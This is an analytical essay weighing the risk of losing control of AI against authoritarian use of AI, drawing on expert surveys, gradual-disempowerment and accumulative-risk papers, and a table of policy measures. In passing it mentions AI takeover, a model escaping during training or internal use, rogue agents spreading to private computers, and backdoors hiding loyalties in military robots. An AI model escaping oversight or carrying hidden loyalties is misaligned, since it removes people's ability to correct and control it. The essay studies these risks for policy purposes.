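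Experts do not clearly rank either danger above the other. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over three rounds, in which they could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. On average, the experts gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took new measures, compared with 18.0% for centralised power and about 17% for misaligned AI. The 95% confidence intervals for the first two overlap heavily, at roughly 17% to 26% for dangerous capabilities and 12% to 25% for centralised power.

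These categories only loosely match the dispute. Dangerous capabilities include misuse by people, and centralised power includes an unfair division of wealth. A financial loss of more than $100 billion also counted as a catastrophe, so the figures are not estimates of extinction or permanent tyranny.

### Losing power without a coup or a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which people lose power without a coup or an AI rebellion. It argues that governments serve people partly because of elections, but also because they need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and that companies serve people because they need workers and customers. By the paper's figures, labour in the United States has received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending.

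If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, firms and states that keep people on will lose to those that do not. As wages shrink, people spend less and pay less tax. Governments and companies then have less reason to serve people and more power to ignore them, since AI can help police predict and stop protests. Companies can also use their new wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the process harder to reverse. In the worst case, people cannot afford food or land because AI systems outbid them for resources.

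In this scenario, every AI may do exactly what its owner asks, so solving the technical problem of control would not prevent the outcome. Electing decent leaders might not either, since they would face the same competition. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a remedy in one area can cause trouble in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they then rely on a government that no longer needs them. The researchers suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions and taxing AI revenue, but say nobody has a plausible plan to stop the process.

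Some writers compare governments that do not need their people's taxes to states that live on oil income, which have less need to answer to taxpayers. But Norway earns a great deal from oil and has remained a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found any. People may be able to keep control of a government that does not need their taxes if they build strong institutions first.

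Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts describe societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to mobilise against AI, perhaps violently, before the most advanced systems exist, because they believe those systems are coming. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect economic competition to weaken it. Much therefore depends on when people resist, because strikes and protests work best while employers and governments still need the people taking part.

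*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from an accumulative one, in which smaller harms weaken society until it collapses after a shock. In the paper's scenario for 2040, AI has spread propaganda, surveillance and unemployment. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust the news riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. In this scenario, present harms are early stages of an existential risk, so it makes little sense to rank one above the other.

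Kasirzadeh's argument is weakest on whether the collapse would be permanent, because people have recovered from earlier collapses. She replies that the modern world is so connected that a local failure can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic shows that damage can spread quickly, but most economies recovered from it, so it doesn't show that the damage would last. Her scenario also requires many things to go wrong together.

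One can also treat a tyrant with AI and an AI out of control as two forms of unaccountable power. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) comes close to this view. It recommends independent oversight bodies that can demand evidence, along with competition between public, private and open models, and warns that a single central authority can fail badly. Courts, inspectors and a free press help against both dangers, but they do not give engineers a way to control a superintelligence. Even an honest, elected government could lose control of one, and voters might not survive to hold it accountable.

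### Four measures

Officials mostly decide on particular measures, and the ranking matters most when a measure reduces one danger and increases the other.

| Measure | Loss of control | Authoritarian use | Do the aims conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute monitoring | Helps governments enforce a halt | Can expose secret projects or users' conversations | Depends on what inspectors see |
| Single national AGI project | Allows one set of safeguards, but may race | Gives one government the best AI | Yes, sharply |
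| Limits on government surveillance | Protect people who give warnings | Protect opponents and protesters | Rarely |
| Public testing and disclosure | Reveal dangerous behaviour | Reveal hidden loyalties and abuses | Mainly over secret details |

Barnett and Scher would have governments monitor the specialised chips used to train the most capable models. This monitoring could also reveal a secret military project. Inspectors can count chips and measure how much computing a data centre does without reading anyone's messages. If they can also see what the chips are computing, they may be able to read users' conversations, as a critic of Plan A warned. Barnett and Scher rate the risk that their own Off Switch leads to a harmful permanent regime as medium, but its other risks as low. Several independent bodies that could see only how much computing was done would be much safer than one agency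 that could read everything.

A single national project creates a more basic conflict. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a project led by the United States and its allies that might replace perhaps four leading projects with one. This project would allow better security and higher safety standards than private companies have, but would also concentrate power.

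Suppose, using invented figures, that each of four projects has an independent 5% chance of losing control of its AI. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, compared with 5% for a single project with the same safeguards. Now suppose that a would-be dictator has a 5% chance of capturing any one project, and that any project left free could help people resist. The dictator would have to capture all four to succeed, and the chance of that is 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million, compared with 5% if there were only one project. Merging the four projects into one therefore cuts the danger of losing control by almost three-quarters but multiplies the danger of dictatorship by 8,000.

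Real projects are not independent. Four companies may share the same flawed method, and a president can pressure all of them at once. Both possibilities make the merger matter less, but the same logic still applies in each case. One careless project can be enough to cause a loss of control, while a dictator has to deal with every project that might resist.

The merger may not make AI safer if the government wants the project to beat a rival. A rushed project could easily have more than a 5% chance of losing control. Barnett and Scher rate a racing American project as high-risk for loss of control, war and a harmful permanent regime. A democracy that races to stop tyrants could therefore lose the safety benefit of centralising AI while keeping the political danger.

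*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* treats preventing autocracies from dominating the world as a key American priority, but warns that racing may not be a workable way to do it. It proposes a board with legal power from Congress to block the training of new models, audits, a protected channel for staff who disagree, and contingency plans in case insiders try to seize power. These measures would be valuable under a president who obeys the law, but one prepared to defy the courts could defy the board too, and no outside company would have comparable AI to help people resist.

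Limits on government surveillance are much easier to combine with safety. They protect people who protest or refuse orders, as well as engineers and journalists who report that an AI project is unsafe. The limits need not prevent inspections of data centres. They could conflict with safety if rogue AI agents spread to private computers and officials had to search for them, as in RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise. Legislators could allow such searches with a warrant and an end date, though these conditions would not restrain a government that ignores its own laws.

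Public testing helps with both dangers if it starts early enough. O'Sullivan would require developers to demonstrate safety before they deploy a system. That may be too late to prevent loss of control, because a model could escape during training or internal use, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* warns. The same tests can also serve people with different fears. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which compares research in AI ethics and AI safety, found terms for backdoor attacks only in the safety papers, yet a plotter would need a backdoor to hide a loyalty in a military robot.

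Disclosing details of a weakness can help hackers, and disclosing details of a method can help competitors. Restricting open models may keep dangerous ones from spreading, but Richards and colleagues warn that it can also make AI less transparent and help a few companies dominate. Governments could publish results and thresholds but keep attack methods secret, much as with export rules for encryption.

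### Disagreements of fact and of value

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. The speakers disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and much less about values. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

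This is good evidence about optimists and pessimists on one podcast, though weaker evidence about people who agree that AI is dangerous but fear different things. Speakers also left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated, so the language models had to infer them and may have missed some disagreements about values.

The ranking depends mostly on how soon AGI arrives and whether developers can find and correct a model's dangerous aims as it improves. If AGI is decades away, officials can concentrate on surveillance now and still have time to prepare for a loss of control, but the progress of 2026 makes that timeline less likely. If developers can find and correct dangerous aims, the main question is who gives the model orders, and authoritarian use should come first. If they cannot, it hardly matters who builds a superintelligence. The incidents of July 2026 did not settle whether they can.

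The remaining factual question is whether governments with powerful AI will restrain themselves. Giving democracies central control is much less dangerous if they keep to their own limits. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is mixed evidence, since the courts only partly restrained officials.

Even if everyone agreed on these questions, they would still disagree about values, and no experiment can settle that disagreement. Suppose, for illustration, that permanent tyranny has a 10% chance and extinction a 5% chance. If extinction is twice as bad, the expected harms are equal. Someone who counts every future generation will think extinction is far more than twice as bad, while someone who would rather die than live under a permanent tyranny may think it is less than twice as bad. Loi and colleagues reject this kind of comparison when it treats violations of basic rights as harms that benefits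 elsewhere can simply outweigh.

Extra effort may also achieve more against a smaller danger than a larger one. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues questioned expected cost-effective measures to lower the chance of catastrophe from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities, and from 18% to 11% for centralised power. These reductions are proportionally similar, at about 44% and 39%. The comparison is rough because the experts imagined their own sets of measures, but it gives officials little reason to put all their effort into either danger.
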